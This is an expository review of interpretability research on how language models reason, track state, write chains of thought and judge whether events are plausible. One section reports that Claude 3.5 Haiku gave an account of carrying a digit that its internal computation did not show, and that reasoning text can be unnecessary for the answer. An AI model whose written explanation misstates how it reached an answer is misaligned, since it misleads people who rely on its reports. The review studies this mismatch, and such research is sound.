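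2. In layer 2, the attention head looks for the link that ends in G and brings back C.
3. In layer 3, it looks for the link that ends in C and brings back B.
4. In layer 4, it reaches A, the current node. The model now has the whole path and can answer B.

With six layers, this method can climb at most five links. Brinkmann and colleagues tested it by replacing a head's output on one tree with its output on another. If the head in layer 3 only finds the node two links above the goal, its outputs should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node there. For paths of up to five links, these replacements left performance almost unchanged. This is stronger evidence than showing that the head matters, because it tests what information the head contributes.

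For longer paths, the model also uses tokens that are not otherwise needed, such as commas. At these positions, it climbs from other nodes in the tree in parallel and stores the partial paths. If one position holds A → E → B and the final token holds B → C → G, the model can join them at B. When the researchers replaced the vectors at these positions with vectors from other trees, performance did not change on paths of up to four links, changed minimally at five links, and changed significantly on longer paths.

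This tiny model also falls back on a heuristic when its algorithm would need more layers than the model has. In the last two layers, attention raises the scores of the current node's children if they have children of their own. A child with further branches need not lead to the goal, but choosing one often helps when the goal is still far away.

The detailed analysis covers only prompts that list the links from the bottom of the tree upwards. Unlike ordinary text, the training data also used one token for a node at the start of a link and another for the same node at the end of a link.

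### Reading reasoning from attention

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, looked for reasoning trees in GPT-2 and LLaMA 7B. A reasoning tree shows which statements are needed to answer a question and in what order they combine. They tried to recover the tree with a method called MechanisticProbe, which uses how strongly the last token attends to each part of the prompt.

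A simple classifier first uses these attention weights to predict which statements are useful. A second classifier then predicts where each useful statement belongs in the tree. Hou and colleagues compared the results with those from an untrained model:

Score = (F1(model) − F1(untrained model)) / (1 − F1(untrained model))

F1 measures how well the classifier does, so a score of 0% means no better than with an untrained model, and 100% means perfect.

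One study fine-tuned GPT-2 to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. The reasoning tree for the fourth smallest, for example, has the four smallest numbers at the bottom and the answer at the top. The fine-tuned models scored 77 to 94% for finding the k smallest numbers and 88 to 98% for ordering them. Their early layers attended to those numbers, and their top layers selected the answer.

LLaMA answered logic puzzles and school science questions after seeing four examples, while a probe tried to identify the useful statements and their order from the model's attention. On puzzles with one reasoning step, the probe's score for ordering the useful statements stayed between 78 and 93%. Its score for finding them fell from 45% with four statements in the prompt to 9% with 24, yet LLaMA still answered 86% of the longest puzzles correctly. On the science questions, the probe found the useful statements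 almost perfectly, but LLaMA answered only about 56% correctly. A clear attention pattern is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer.

Attention weights show which positions a head reads from, but not what information it takes or what later layers do with it. In a logic puzzle, the useful statements may share names or other words with the question, so a head that matches words could attend to them without any reasoning.

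Hou and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 depends on the heads behind these patterns. Removing the 10% of heads most focused on numbers of a particular size sharply reduced accuracy, while removing 40% of those focused on particular positions had little effect. The size-related heads therefore matter, but this does not establish that the model follows the tree, because any method of finding the fourth smallest number would need information about size. For LLaMA, the evidence is only correlational. Accuracy rose with the score for ordering statements (a correlation of 0.71), and the model's answers on examples with high scores were also less sensitive to changes in irrelevant statements.

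### Keeping track of changes

Some problems require a model to keep track of a situation as it changes, such as finding the final order of a row of objects after a series of shuffles. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. Many other problems, including evaluating logical expressions, can be converted into shuffles of five objects.

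A model could apply one shuffle per layer, but it would then need about 100 layers. A faster method combines neighbouring shuffles first. With four shuffles, it uses the fact that

a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

One layer can work out both pairs of shuffles at once, and the next can combine the results. Each layer doubles the number of shuffles covered, so seven layers are enough for 100. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm. Joining partial paths in a tree works in a similar way.

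The researchers tested which method the models used by restoring the vectors for the first part of a sequence at different layers and checking whether the right answer returned. They also trained probes to predict the final order. Both results matched the doubling pattern and gave no evidence that the models applied the shuffles one at a time. Shuffles of three objects can also be tracked with a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is, but the models did not seem to use that method either.

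Some models added a shortcut. Every shuffle is equivalent to a series of swaps between two objects, and for a given shuffle the number of swaps is either always odd or always even. Early layers in these models computed whether the total was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible final orders. Later layers found the correct order among the other half with something like the associative algorithm. Models with the shortcut tended to learn more slowly and do worse on long sequences. Both types were almost perfect up to roughly the length they had trained on and much worse beyond it.

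The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models usually learned the plain associative algorithm if they had already trained on ordinary text, and the version with the shortcut if they had not. Models that were first taught to predict odd or even were more likely to learn the shortcut version. Li and colleagues caution that their tests can rule methods out but cannot prove that a model follows one exactly.

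### From small models to large ones

The Clock algorithm is the best evidence here that a method found in a tiny model can also appear in a much larger one trained on ordinary text. But in the larger models, researchers have mainly confirmed how numbers and sums are represented, and have not yet confirmed the step that combines two numbers. For path-finding, Brinkmann and colleagues say it is unclear whether large language models use similar mechanisms. Li and colleagues leave the same question open for situations described in ordinary language.

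Fine-tuning a pretrained model does not fully solve this problem, because it can create the mechanism that researchers then find. Before fine-tuning, the late MLPs in Pythia 2.8B, apart from the one in the last layer, showed almost no activity on sums with three numbers. After Stolfo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on such sums, it got about 40% of them right, and the late MLPs had become important.

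Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that models contain a range of mechanisms, from memorised text to compact circuits that capture a general principle, and that the more sophisticated ones do not replace the simpler ones. The path-finding model and the models with the odd-or-even shortcut fit this view. Asking which mechanism handles a given problem, and where it stops working, is more useful than classifying a whole model as reasoning or relying on heuristics.

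Tests of current models show where their methods stop working. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a set of problems with four levels of difficulty that correspond to different ways of changing a variable in a computer program. The table summarises how leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did.

| Change | Example | Result |
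|---|---|---|
| Set a value once | let x = 4 | Good |
| Replace it with a new value | x = 4, later x = 2 | Good |
| Calculate it from the old value | x = x + 5 | Much worse on longer sequences |
| Copy or swap variables | (x, y) = (y, x) | Much worse on longer sequences, near zero on the hardest |

Shuffling three objects belongs to the third level and shuffling five to the fourth. Smaller open models, including versions of Olmo 3 7B, had trouble with the second level and failed completely at the fourth. Transformers trained directly on the problems could not handle longer sequences even at the first level. Models with recurrent parts, which update a stored state as they read, handled longer sequences fully at the first three levels and to a limited extent at the fourth.

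These tests measure behaviour, so they do not show what procedure the leading models use. But a lack of layers probably does not fully explain their failures. StateBench goes up to about 64,000 changes, and a model that doubled the number of changes it covered at each layer would need only 16 layers to cover them all. The leading models may never have learned such a method, or they may have learned one that works only on shorter sequences, as the models that Li and colleagues trained did.

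## What changes inside a model when it writes its reasoning out?

A model that answers a question immediately has one pass through its layers to find the answer. If it first writes that Dallas is in Texas, it gets another pass for every token it writes, and the later passes can use the word "Texas". The weights and the number of layers stay the same, but information can now also pass through the text the model has written.

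If a model doesn't write out its reasoning, it may identify Texas too late in the pass for the layers that look up the state's capital. Once it has written "Texas", the word becomes input to the first layer, and every layer can use it. Pan and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of 20 benchmarks in which written reasoning, or chain of thought, helped mainly with maths and symbolic logic, where each step tends to depend on the last, and often made little difference on common-sense questions.

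### A loop made of two attention heads

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained tiny transformers on tasks that repeat one operation many times. In one task, the model reads a row of 0s and 1s and has to say whether the number of 1s is even (0) or odd (1). It writes the running result after each digit:

s(t) = F(s(t−1), x(t))

Here x(t) is the next digit, s(t−1) is the last result, and F gives 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. For the input 1 0 1 1, the model should write 1 1 0 1. Suppose it has written the first two results. The input fills positions 1 to 4, an end marker is at position 5, and the latest result is at position 7.

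1. The head in layer 1 finds the end marker. From the two positions, the model can work out which digit it needs next: 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
2. The head in layer 2 attends to position 3 and copies the digit there, which is 1.
3. The MLP in layer 2 compares this digit with the latest result, which is also 1, and the model writes 0.

The next pass starts from the new result. Cabannes and colleagues call the whole arrangement an iteration head, although it uses two heads.

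Their two-layer models learned this attention pattern. When the researchers blocked either head from attending to its target, accuracy fell to near chance. When they left only these two routes open, accuracy stayed perfect. They also retrained only the layer 2 MLP of a model that had learned to copy its input, and the model then solved the odd-or-even task perfectly. The heads keep track of the place in the loop, and the MLP performs the operation.

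The claim that large language models contain similar loops is only a conjecture. Unlike in ordinary reasoning, every result in these tasks is a single token, and the next input is always at a predictable position. Even the tiny models sometimes learned other solutions.

Meaningless extra tokens can also help. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which models solved harder problems after producing a row of dots or a special "pause" token, and attribute the benefit to extra computational depth. But the loop above could not work with only dots, because it needs to read the previous result.

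### Step-by-step reasoning in Llama 2

Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, studied Llama 2 7B, a full-sized language model with 32 layers and 1,024 attention heads. They used puzzles about invented categories so that the model could not rely on memorised facts. In one puzzle, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the model has to work out whether Max is bright. After some worked examples, the model writes out its reasoning. It restates that Max is a lempus, adds that lempuses are tumpuses and concludes that Max is a tumpus. It then adds that tumpuses are bright and concludes that Max is bright.

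The researchers divided this text into ten steps of three kinds: choosing what to use next, copying a statement, and drawing a new conclusion. The attention heads for the three kinds overlapped heavily, although the researchers had expected each kind to have its own. The heads they had selected for drawing conclusions could handle all ten steps. With about 400 heads working normally and the rest mean-ablated, the model kept over 90% of its accuracy. Those 400 heads are still a large part of the network, so the result narrows the search for a circuit but doesn't identify one.

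The model's behaviour changes about halfway through its layers. A probe that tests whether the puzzle links two names works best between layers 10 and 15. From about layer 16, the attention heads' outputs begin to follow the statements in the prompt when decoded into words. All the heads that write the answer to a step are also in this upper half. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the lower half moves information between related names and the upper half uses it to produce the next step. This resembles factual recall, in which early layers add information about the subject to its representation and later heads extract an attribute.

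The boundary may be less sharp than it looks. Two of the three measurements convert the heads' outputs directly into words, which works poorly in early layers, so they could miss lower heads that also follow the prompt. The researchers used a four-layer network as the probe after a linear one failed, and a probe that flexible may compute some of what it appears to detect.

They also traced where the upper heads get each answer. Some heads read it from the question, some from the steps the model has already written, and some from the worked examples, where the same invented word may play a different role. Heads that read from the written steps were most evident when the model had to draw a new conclusion. The model therefore seems to use its own text, but it has other routes at the same time. The tracing does not show how much each route contributes, because it only follows attention and decoded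 vectors.

### Which sentences steer the rest?

Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. Much of the research uses smaller models that DeepSeek made by training existing Llama and Qwen models on text that R1 wrote, a method called distillation.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, asked which sentences in such reasoning matter most. They chose ten maths problems that a distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters solves 25 to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. The responses averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence S, they had the model continue 100 times from just before S and 100 times from just after it, and compared the final answers:

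Importance of S = D(answers when a different sentence replaces S, answers when S stays)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of answers have the same distribution and larger the more the distributions differ. The comparison leaves out continuations in which the model wrote something close to S anyway.

Sentences that make a plan or express doubt scored higher than those that recall facts or calculate. When researchers use a simpler method, interrupting the model after each sentence and demanding an answer, calculations seem to matter most because they bring the model close to the result. But an earlier plan may have made those calculations almost inevitable.

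In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that each of the five digits needs four bits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first digit, 6, is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model switches to a plan to convert the number to decimal, which leads to 419,430 and then to 19. The chance of a correct final answer jumps at sentence 13, before the model has calculated anything new.

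Bogdan and colleagues found "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, usually plans, doubts and checks. The evidence that these heads matter is modest. Removing 512 of the model's 1,920 heads lowered accuracy from 64% to 28% when they were the strongest receiver heads, and to 37% when they were other heads from the same layers. Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. The attention a sentence received from receiver heads correlated only weakly (0.22) with its effect on later sentences, and also depends on the sentence's position in the text. The resampling results are stronger, but they measure the text's influence and don't show how the model produces it.

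### Directions for doubt and backtracking

Reasoning models often abandon an approach and try another, which researchers call backtracking. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) computed a vector for backtracking by averaging a model's activations around backtracking sentences and subtracting its overall average activation. Adding this vector to the residual stream made three distilled models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The researchers used the same method to find vectors for expressing uncertainty and for testing an idea on an example. All of these vectors had their largest effects in the middle layers.

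Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tested whether a vector like this works simply by making the word "Wait" more likely. They used Llama 3.1 8B and the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from it. They computed a vector from the original model's activations on text written by the reasoning model, 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. Adding this vector at layer 10 made the reasoning model backtrack, although it did not directly raise the scores of words such as "wait". It had no such effect on the original model, so distillation seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour.

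Ward and colleagues do not know what the signal means. It is active in much of the text, and the model sometimes backtracks without it, so it is probably one of several triggers.

A model's confidence in an answer may also affect whether it reconsiders that answer. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. Each time a model proposed an answer, they added a prompt asking it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings to get a confidence vector. Adding this vector right after a proposed answer lowered the probability of a word such as "Wait" or "But" by 22 to 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised that probability by 36 to 42 points.

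They also built a vector from the difference between the last proposal, where the model stops, and earlier ones. This vector changed the probability of backtracking about as much as the other one did, but had little effect on the confidence ratings. If the two vectors captured the same thing, they should have had similar effects on both measures. Confidence therefore seems to be something more general that influences whether a model stops. It is far from the only influence, since the ratings correlated only weakly with whether the model then stopped (0.15, when the highest possible value was 0.59).

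When the researchers added the confidence vector from the middle of a response onwards, the models wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens on average and proposed an answer about four fewer times, with little loss of accuracy.

### Do base models already know how to reason?

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning training teaches a model new skills or only when to use the ones it already has. They compared nine reasoning models with the base models they were trained from. Four of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing correct answers. Another four were distilled, and one was trained on examples of reasoning and then with reinforcement learning.

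For each pair, a small sparse autoencoder sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result. The researchers then trained one vector per type to push the base model towards that kind of step. In the final test, the base model wrote the answer while the reasoning model followed along. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add. The score is the share of the accuracy gap that this closes:

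Gap recovered = (steered base model − base model) / (reasoning model − base model)

These are the results on a set of 500 maths problems for three reasoning models that all started from Qwen2.5 32B.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 61% | 82% | 96% | 60% |
| R1-Distill | Distillation | 61% | 66% | 98% | 15% |
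| QwQ | Examples, then reinforcement learning | 61% | 66% | 98% | 14% |

Across three maths benchmarks, the average was about 76% for the four models trained only with reinforcement learning and 11% for the others. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds mainly for the first group. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that distillation teaches new ways of reasoning, because the student imitates a teacher that may work differently.

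In the successful cases, the vectors acted on only about 5 to 12% of tokens, too few to dictate the answers. Choosing the type of step at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20 and 28% in the two pairs where the researchers tried it. But the base model had a lot of help, because the reasoning model determined when to intervene and the researchers had trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's next words. All four reinforcement-learning models belong to one family, and the researchers acknowledge that low recovery in the others could mean their method failed to find the right vectors.

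Ward and colleagues' result is compatible with this. Their distilled model reused a signal from its base model, but the base model did not backtrack in response to that signal, so it had only part of what backtracking requires.

### Reasoning features or reasoning words?

Other researchers have looked for reasoning in individual sparse autoencoder features, usually by picking the features whose activations differ most between reasoning text and other text. This method can also pick features that only detect phrases common in reasoning text, such as "Let's break down". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to distinguish such features from ones that track reasoning itself in six open models.

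For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each feature's favourite tokens into the web text, typically three, and measured the change:

d = (average activation with the tokens − average activation without them) / standard deviation

Depending on the combination, 45 to 90% of the features showed at least a small effect (d ≥ 0.2). In the main experiments, 23 to 66% showed a large effect (d ≥ 0.8). No reasoning had been added, so these features respond at least partly to words.

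For 248 of the features that passed this test, the language model Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detects, then tried to disprove its guess. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning so that the feature should not activate. None of the 248 met the researchers' standard for a reasoning feature. Many responded to planning phrases or to the formal style of a textbook problem.

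Ma and colleagues offer a possible reason. A sparse autoencoder has to describe each activation with few features. The word "wait" looks much the same every time, so one feature can capture it, but the reasoning around it varies and would need many.

So the features that this common method selects mostly track the language of reasoning. Models may still represent reasoning internally, spread over many features. The test was also strict, since a single feature had to respond to reasoning in general and hold up under repeated attempts to find counterexamples. A feature for one specific operation, such as carrying a digit, would fail. The study also does not directly test the vectors for backtracking and confidence, which have better support because they change what a model does next. But counting "Wait" is a poor measure of backtracking by itself, so it matters that Cheng and colleagues also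 counted proposed answers and checked accuracy.

### Does the text match the computation?

A model might reach its answer without needing the reasoning it writes out, or the written reasoning might describe a different method from the one the model used. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave an example of the second kind of mismatch when it explained an addition by carrying the 1, although its attribution graph showed no carrying. Such graphs can show whether the reasoning matches the computation for one answer at a time, but *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that the method takes too much work to show how common mismatches are.

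*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, as the models wrote. It compared the probes with a monitor that saw only the text. The probes could identify the answer long before the monitor could on easier questions that mostly require recall, but the gap was smaller on difficult science questions. Stopping the model as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easier questions and 30% on the difficult ones, with similar accuracy. Much of the text on easy questions was therefore unnecessary for the answer, though it may have accurately described how to reach it.

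The difference between easy and difficult questions makes sense given how much a model can compute in one pass. A single pass is enough to recall a fact, so anything the model writes afterwards is optional. If a problem needs more dependent steps than the model's layers can perform, the model has to write down some intermediate results.

The evidence on backtracking is less consistent. Boppana and colleagues found that it occurs almost only in responses where the probes also show a large shift in the predicted answer, which suggests real uncertainty. Yet in about 87% of the responses Cheng and colleagues examined, the model stated the same answer several times, often followed by "Wait", and never proposed a second one. Both findings can be true if the shift happens before the model first states an answer, or if much of the later checking reflects low confidence rather than a competing answer.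 Nobody has yet applied both measurements to the same responses.

Models can backtrack without writing their reasoning out. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason through a series of hidden states instead. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, the leading answer changed from one option to another and stayed there. The abandoned option was usually the wrong answer most similar in meaning to the question, and about half of the changes led to the correct answer.

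## How do models judge whether an everyday event is plausible?

Written reasoning often makes little difference on common-sense questions, which suggests that a model can answer many of them in a single pass. One such question is whether an event could happen. A man could swallow a paintball, for example, but a tree could not kick a ball. Few texts mention either event, so a model probably has to judge the first, for instance, by combining what it has learned about men, swallowing and paintballs.

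### The problem of many right answers

Causal tracing works best when a prompt has one right answer, but a prompt like "People eat" can continue with many words, such as "rice", "meat" or "bread". The prompt also leaves out the object, even though plausibility depends on the subject, verb and object together. For example, soil can absorb oil but not fire.

*Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) avoids both difficulties by giving the model a complete statement and comparing the probabilities it assigns to "True" and "False".

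An event can be plausible without being common. Linguists use the term selectional preference for how well a noun fits a verb, such as "dentist" as the subject of "breathe". *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) explains that plausibility tests put more weight on events that are unusual but possible. A model that relied on how often words occur together would probably reject such events, including one involving a man and a paintball.

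### Tracing plausibility in GPT-2

Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL on two collections of statements. PEP3k has 3,062 statements about physical events, and 20Q has 5,096 statements, such as "Sunglasses block sun", from games of Twenty Questions.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL was barely more accurate than chance, scoring 51.30% on PEP3k and 51.87% on 20Q, and causal tracing showed no clear pattern. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 1,225 PEP3k statements, which raised its accuracy on other PEP3k statements to 77.12%. They traced it again, adding noise to the subject, the verb or the object in separate runs. Restoring the noised word's last token in the early layers now strongly raised the probability of the right answer. The effect in those layers was clearly weaker when they held the MLPs in their corrupted state.

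In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the effect peaked at layer 5 for subjects and verbs and at layer 12 for objects. Meng and colleagues had found the peak for facts at layer 15 in the same model. Gupta and colleagues conclude that plausibility judgments depend on earlier MLP layers than factual recall does.

### Did fine-tuning reveal the pattern or create it?

The lack of a pattern before fine-tuning is weak evidence about what the model knew, because noise can only disrupt a right answer if the model was giving one. GPT-2 XL may have learned a lot about trees and balls without connecting it to the words "True" and "False". About 1,200 statements also seem too few to teach a model much about the physical world, so most of the knowledge behind its later answers probably came from its original training.

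But fine-tuning can change which layers a model uses to process knowledge it already has. Here, fine-tuning taught the model to use what it knew to judge plausibility, and the early-layer pattern may be part of that new skill. Similarly, in arithmetic, Stolfo and colleagues found that late MLPs became important for sums of three numbers only after they had fine-tuned the model on such sums.

Another result from Gupta and colleagues makes this a serious possibility. They corrected some of the model's mistakes by editing its weights at the verb, then ran causal tracing on the corrected statements. Restoring the verb's last token now had an effect of 0.468, compared with 0.200 in a model corrected with more fine-tuning. They take this as confirmation that they edited the right place, but it also shows that changing the weights at one place can make causal tracing point to it.

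The early peak has other possible explanations too. In the first few layers, the vector at a word represents little besides the word itself, so restoring it mostly undoes the noise. The effect weakens when the MLPs are held fixed, which is better evidence that those layers do something useful. The depth of the peak may also depend on wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how the prompt expressed it. Gupta and colleagues averaged over many statements, which reduces the effect of any one wording, but their statements differ greatly in form from Meng and colleagues' prompts.

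A clearer test would trace a model that can judge plausibility without fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues lacked the computing resources to study models larger than GPT-2 XL.

### Correcting a judgment

Gupta and colleagues adapted the MEMIT editing method to repair the fine-tuned models' mistakes, and called the result MEMIT-CSK (for "commonsense knowledge"). MEMIT edits at the subject, in five layers ending at the one with the largest tracing effect. For MEMIT-CSK, they also allowed edits at the verb or object, and considered the group of three or five neighbouring layers with the highest average effect. Suppose the effects in layers 1 to 8 are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. MEMIT would edit layers 1 to 5, which average 0.22, but of the groups of five, layers 4 to 8 have the highest average, 0.38.

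The table shows GPT-2 XL's F1 scores after each kind of correction.

| Correction | PEP3k | 20Q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| More fine-tuning, stopped early | 80.9 | 77.4 |
| Edit at the subject | 84.7 | 86.5 |
| Edit at the verb | 91.9 | 79.0 |
| Edit at the object | 86.7 | 88.1 |

These scores include the statements that the researchers corrected, so they mainly measure how well each method corrects those statements. On PEP3k, the verb edit fixed 88% of the mistakes but made 7% of the correct answers wrong. The best place to edit differed between the two collections, and the researchers do not know whether one place would work best in general.

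To test how far the corrections spread, the researchers took 265 PEP3k statements that both models had judged wrongly and had GPT-3 write variations of them. The table shows the percentage that GPT-2 XL judged correctly, except in the last row, which shows how often it kept its earlier judgment of statements that the edit should not affect.

| Test | Example | Before | Subject edit | Verb edit | Object edit |
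|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited statement | Soil absorbs oil | 0% | 72% | 88% | 75% |
| Similar subject | Dirt absorbs oil | 21% | 28% | 57% | 58% |
| Similar verb | Soil consumes oil | 23% | 57% | 34% | 54% |
| Similar object | Soil absorbs grease | 23% | 59% | 71% | 28% |
| Paraphrase | Dirt soaks up oil | 34% | 48% | 37% | 44% |
| Reason | Soil is porous, so it can absorb oil | 31% | 36% | 31% | 35% |
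| Should not change | Soil absorbs fire | 100% | 73% | 58% | 58% |

An edit usually carried over to reworded sentences that kept the edited word, but much less often to those that replaced it with a similar word. After an edit at "absorbs", for instance, the model is more likely to accept that soil absorbs grease than that soil consumes oil. This fits how MEMIT works, since it ties the new output to the model's activations at one word. The edits also changed many judgments that should have stayed the same.

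The edits barely changed how often the model accepted the reasons for a judgment. On PEP3k, it accepted 31.13% of them before the edits and between 31.13% and 35.85% afterwards. On 20Q, it accepted 39.38% before and between 37.80% and 41.90% afterwards. An edit can therefore reverse the model's judgment of a statement while the model still rejects most of the reasons for the new judgment.

This is a harder test than researchers usually apply to edited facts. The usual tests check what follows from a fact. For example, if Watts Humphrey studied at Harvard, he studied in the Boston area. This test checks a reason that supports the judgment but does not follow from it, so someone can learn that soil absorbs oil without learning that soil is porous. Many of the reasons are also longer than the statements in the fine-tuning data, or contain a negation, which may partly explain the low scores before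 editing.

Fine-tuning for a fixed number of rounds raised acceptance of the PEP3k reasons to 62%, but the model then kept only 26% of the judgments that should not have changed. The right answer for every reason is "True", so a model that had only become more likely to answer "True" would also have scored well on acceptance.

### Common sense in free text

People rarely express common sense as true-or-false statements, though that format avoids the problem of many right answers. Huang and colleagues (2024) studied longer answers in *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs*. They turned ATOMIC, a database of everyday causes and effects, into 15,600 prompts covering 23 types of relation. For example, the target answer to "PersonX about to get married, as a result, PersonX wants to" is "live happily ever after".

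The targets average 16 tokens, so there is no single word whose probability the researchers could track. In their version of causal tracing, the model instead writes an answer after each restoration, and two other models rate how similar it is to the target:

Contribution of a layer = (similarity rated by GPT-4 + similarity rated by LLaMA-3 8B) / 2

They also replaced "PersonX" with several names and kept only the locations common to all versions, which should remove the effects of any particular name. The measure still has only one target, so a sensible answer such as "plan the wedding" could get a low rating.

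Across 2,300 prompts, the MLP layers that contributed most were mainly in the early and middle parts of the network, while the important attention layers were scattered over most of its depth. Huang and colleagues contrast this with facts, which they describe as usually stored in fixed MLP layers.

The evidence for the contrast is weak. The tracing diagrams compare one fact, that Apple owns Beats Music, with one common-sense prompt. A larger comparison uses 1,150 examples of each kind and measures how much each layer changes the vector passing through it. But the paper first treats a similarity near zero between a layer's input and output as a sign that the layer matters most, and later as a sign that it matters little. More recent work has also found that facts are less localised than this contrast assumes.

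Huang and colleagues then built an editing method that picks the layers separately for each prompt and changes both MLP and attention weights. In GPT-J, its edits succeeded 60.3% of the time, compared with 45.6% for MEMIT. Removing the attention edits lowered the success rate by only 1.8 points, while removing the MLP edits lowered it by 41.5 points to 18.8%, close to GPT-J's 14.5% before editing. Successful edits are limited evidence of where a model stores knowledge, but these results give little support to the paper's claim that attention layers are crucial for editing common sense.

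### Improbable, impossible and inconceivable

Researchers can look for plausibility in a model's internal vectors instead of asking the model whether an event is plausible. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 sets of short event descriptions for *Shades of Zero*. The descriptions in each set differ only in their endings.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Probable | Baking a cake inside an oven |
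| Improbable | Baking a cake inside an airfryer |
| Impossible | Baking a cake inside a freezer |
| Inconceivable | Baking a cake inside a sigh |

An impossible event breaks a law of nature but could happen in a story, whereas an inconceivable one makes no sense in any world. In one study, 149 people readily told the two apart, although another experiment found that people rate both as having almost no chance of happening. Language models also distinguish them, in that they assign different probabilities to descriptions of impossible and inconceivable events.

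Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, used these sets to find directions in the residual stream that separate the categories. They ran a model on matching sentences from two categories, such as probable and impossible, and saved the vector at the final full stop. By then the model has read the subject, verb and object. They averaged the differences:

v = average of (h(probable sentence) − h(impossible sentence))

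They built a vector v for each of the six pairs of categories and chose the layer that best separated held-out sentences. To compare two new sentences, they calculated h·v for each and treated the one with the higher value as more probable.

The researchers tested the vectors on three other collections of sentences. They compared eleven models, from the smallest GPT-2 to OLMo 2 13B: four sizes of GPT-2, three of OLMo 2, and two each of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat the probability of the whole sentence for every pair of categories the researchers could test, but results for smaller models were mixed.

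Some test sentences rule out simple explanations. The inconceivable sentences used to build the vectors all end in abstract words such as "sigh" or "yesterday", so a vector might only detect abstract words. But in the larger models, the vectors also separated "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words. They also worked on "The scientific research was funded by the microscope", where sentence probability was systematically misleading because the words "microscope" and "research" often occur together.

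Lepori and colleagues found that models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. The distinctions appeared in this order from earlier to later layers, from smaller to larger models, and over the training of OLMo 2 7B. Young children also have trouble telling improbable events from impossible ones.

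### A match with human judgments

People disagree about borderline cases, and the vectors partly capture this disagreement. Lepori and colleagues measured each sentence along three of the vectors and fitted a simple statistical model to predict how many people choose each category. They always tested the model on a sentence left out of the fitting. The table shows the predicted share of people who consider an event possible, using Gemma 2 9B.

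| Someone is about to... | People | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The vectors also predicted human responses better than sentence probability did in all three collections that included such responses. The researchers fitted the predictions to human answers, so the match shows that Gemma contains the information, but not that it would give these answers if asked.

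Lepori and colleagues also compared the vectors with people's ratings of sentences. The vector separating probable from improbable events closely tracked how likely people thought an event was. The vector separating impossible from inconceivable events mainly tracked how easily people could picture the scene. This may help explain how people tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, even though they rate both as equally unlikely.

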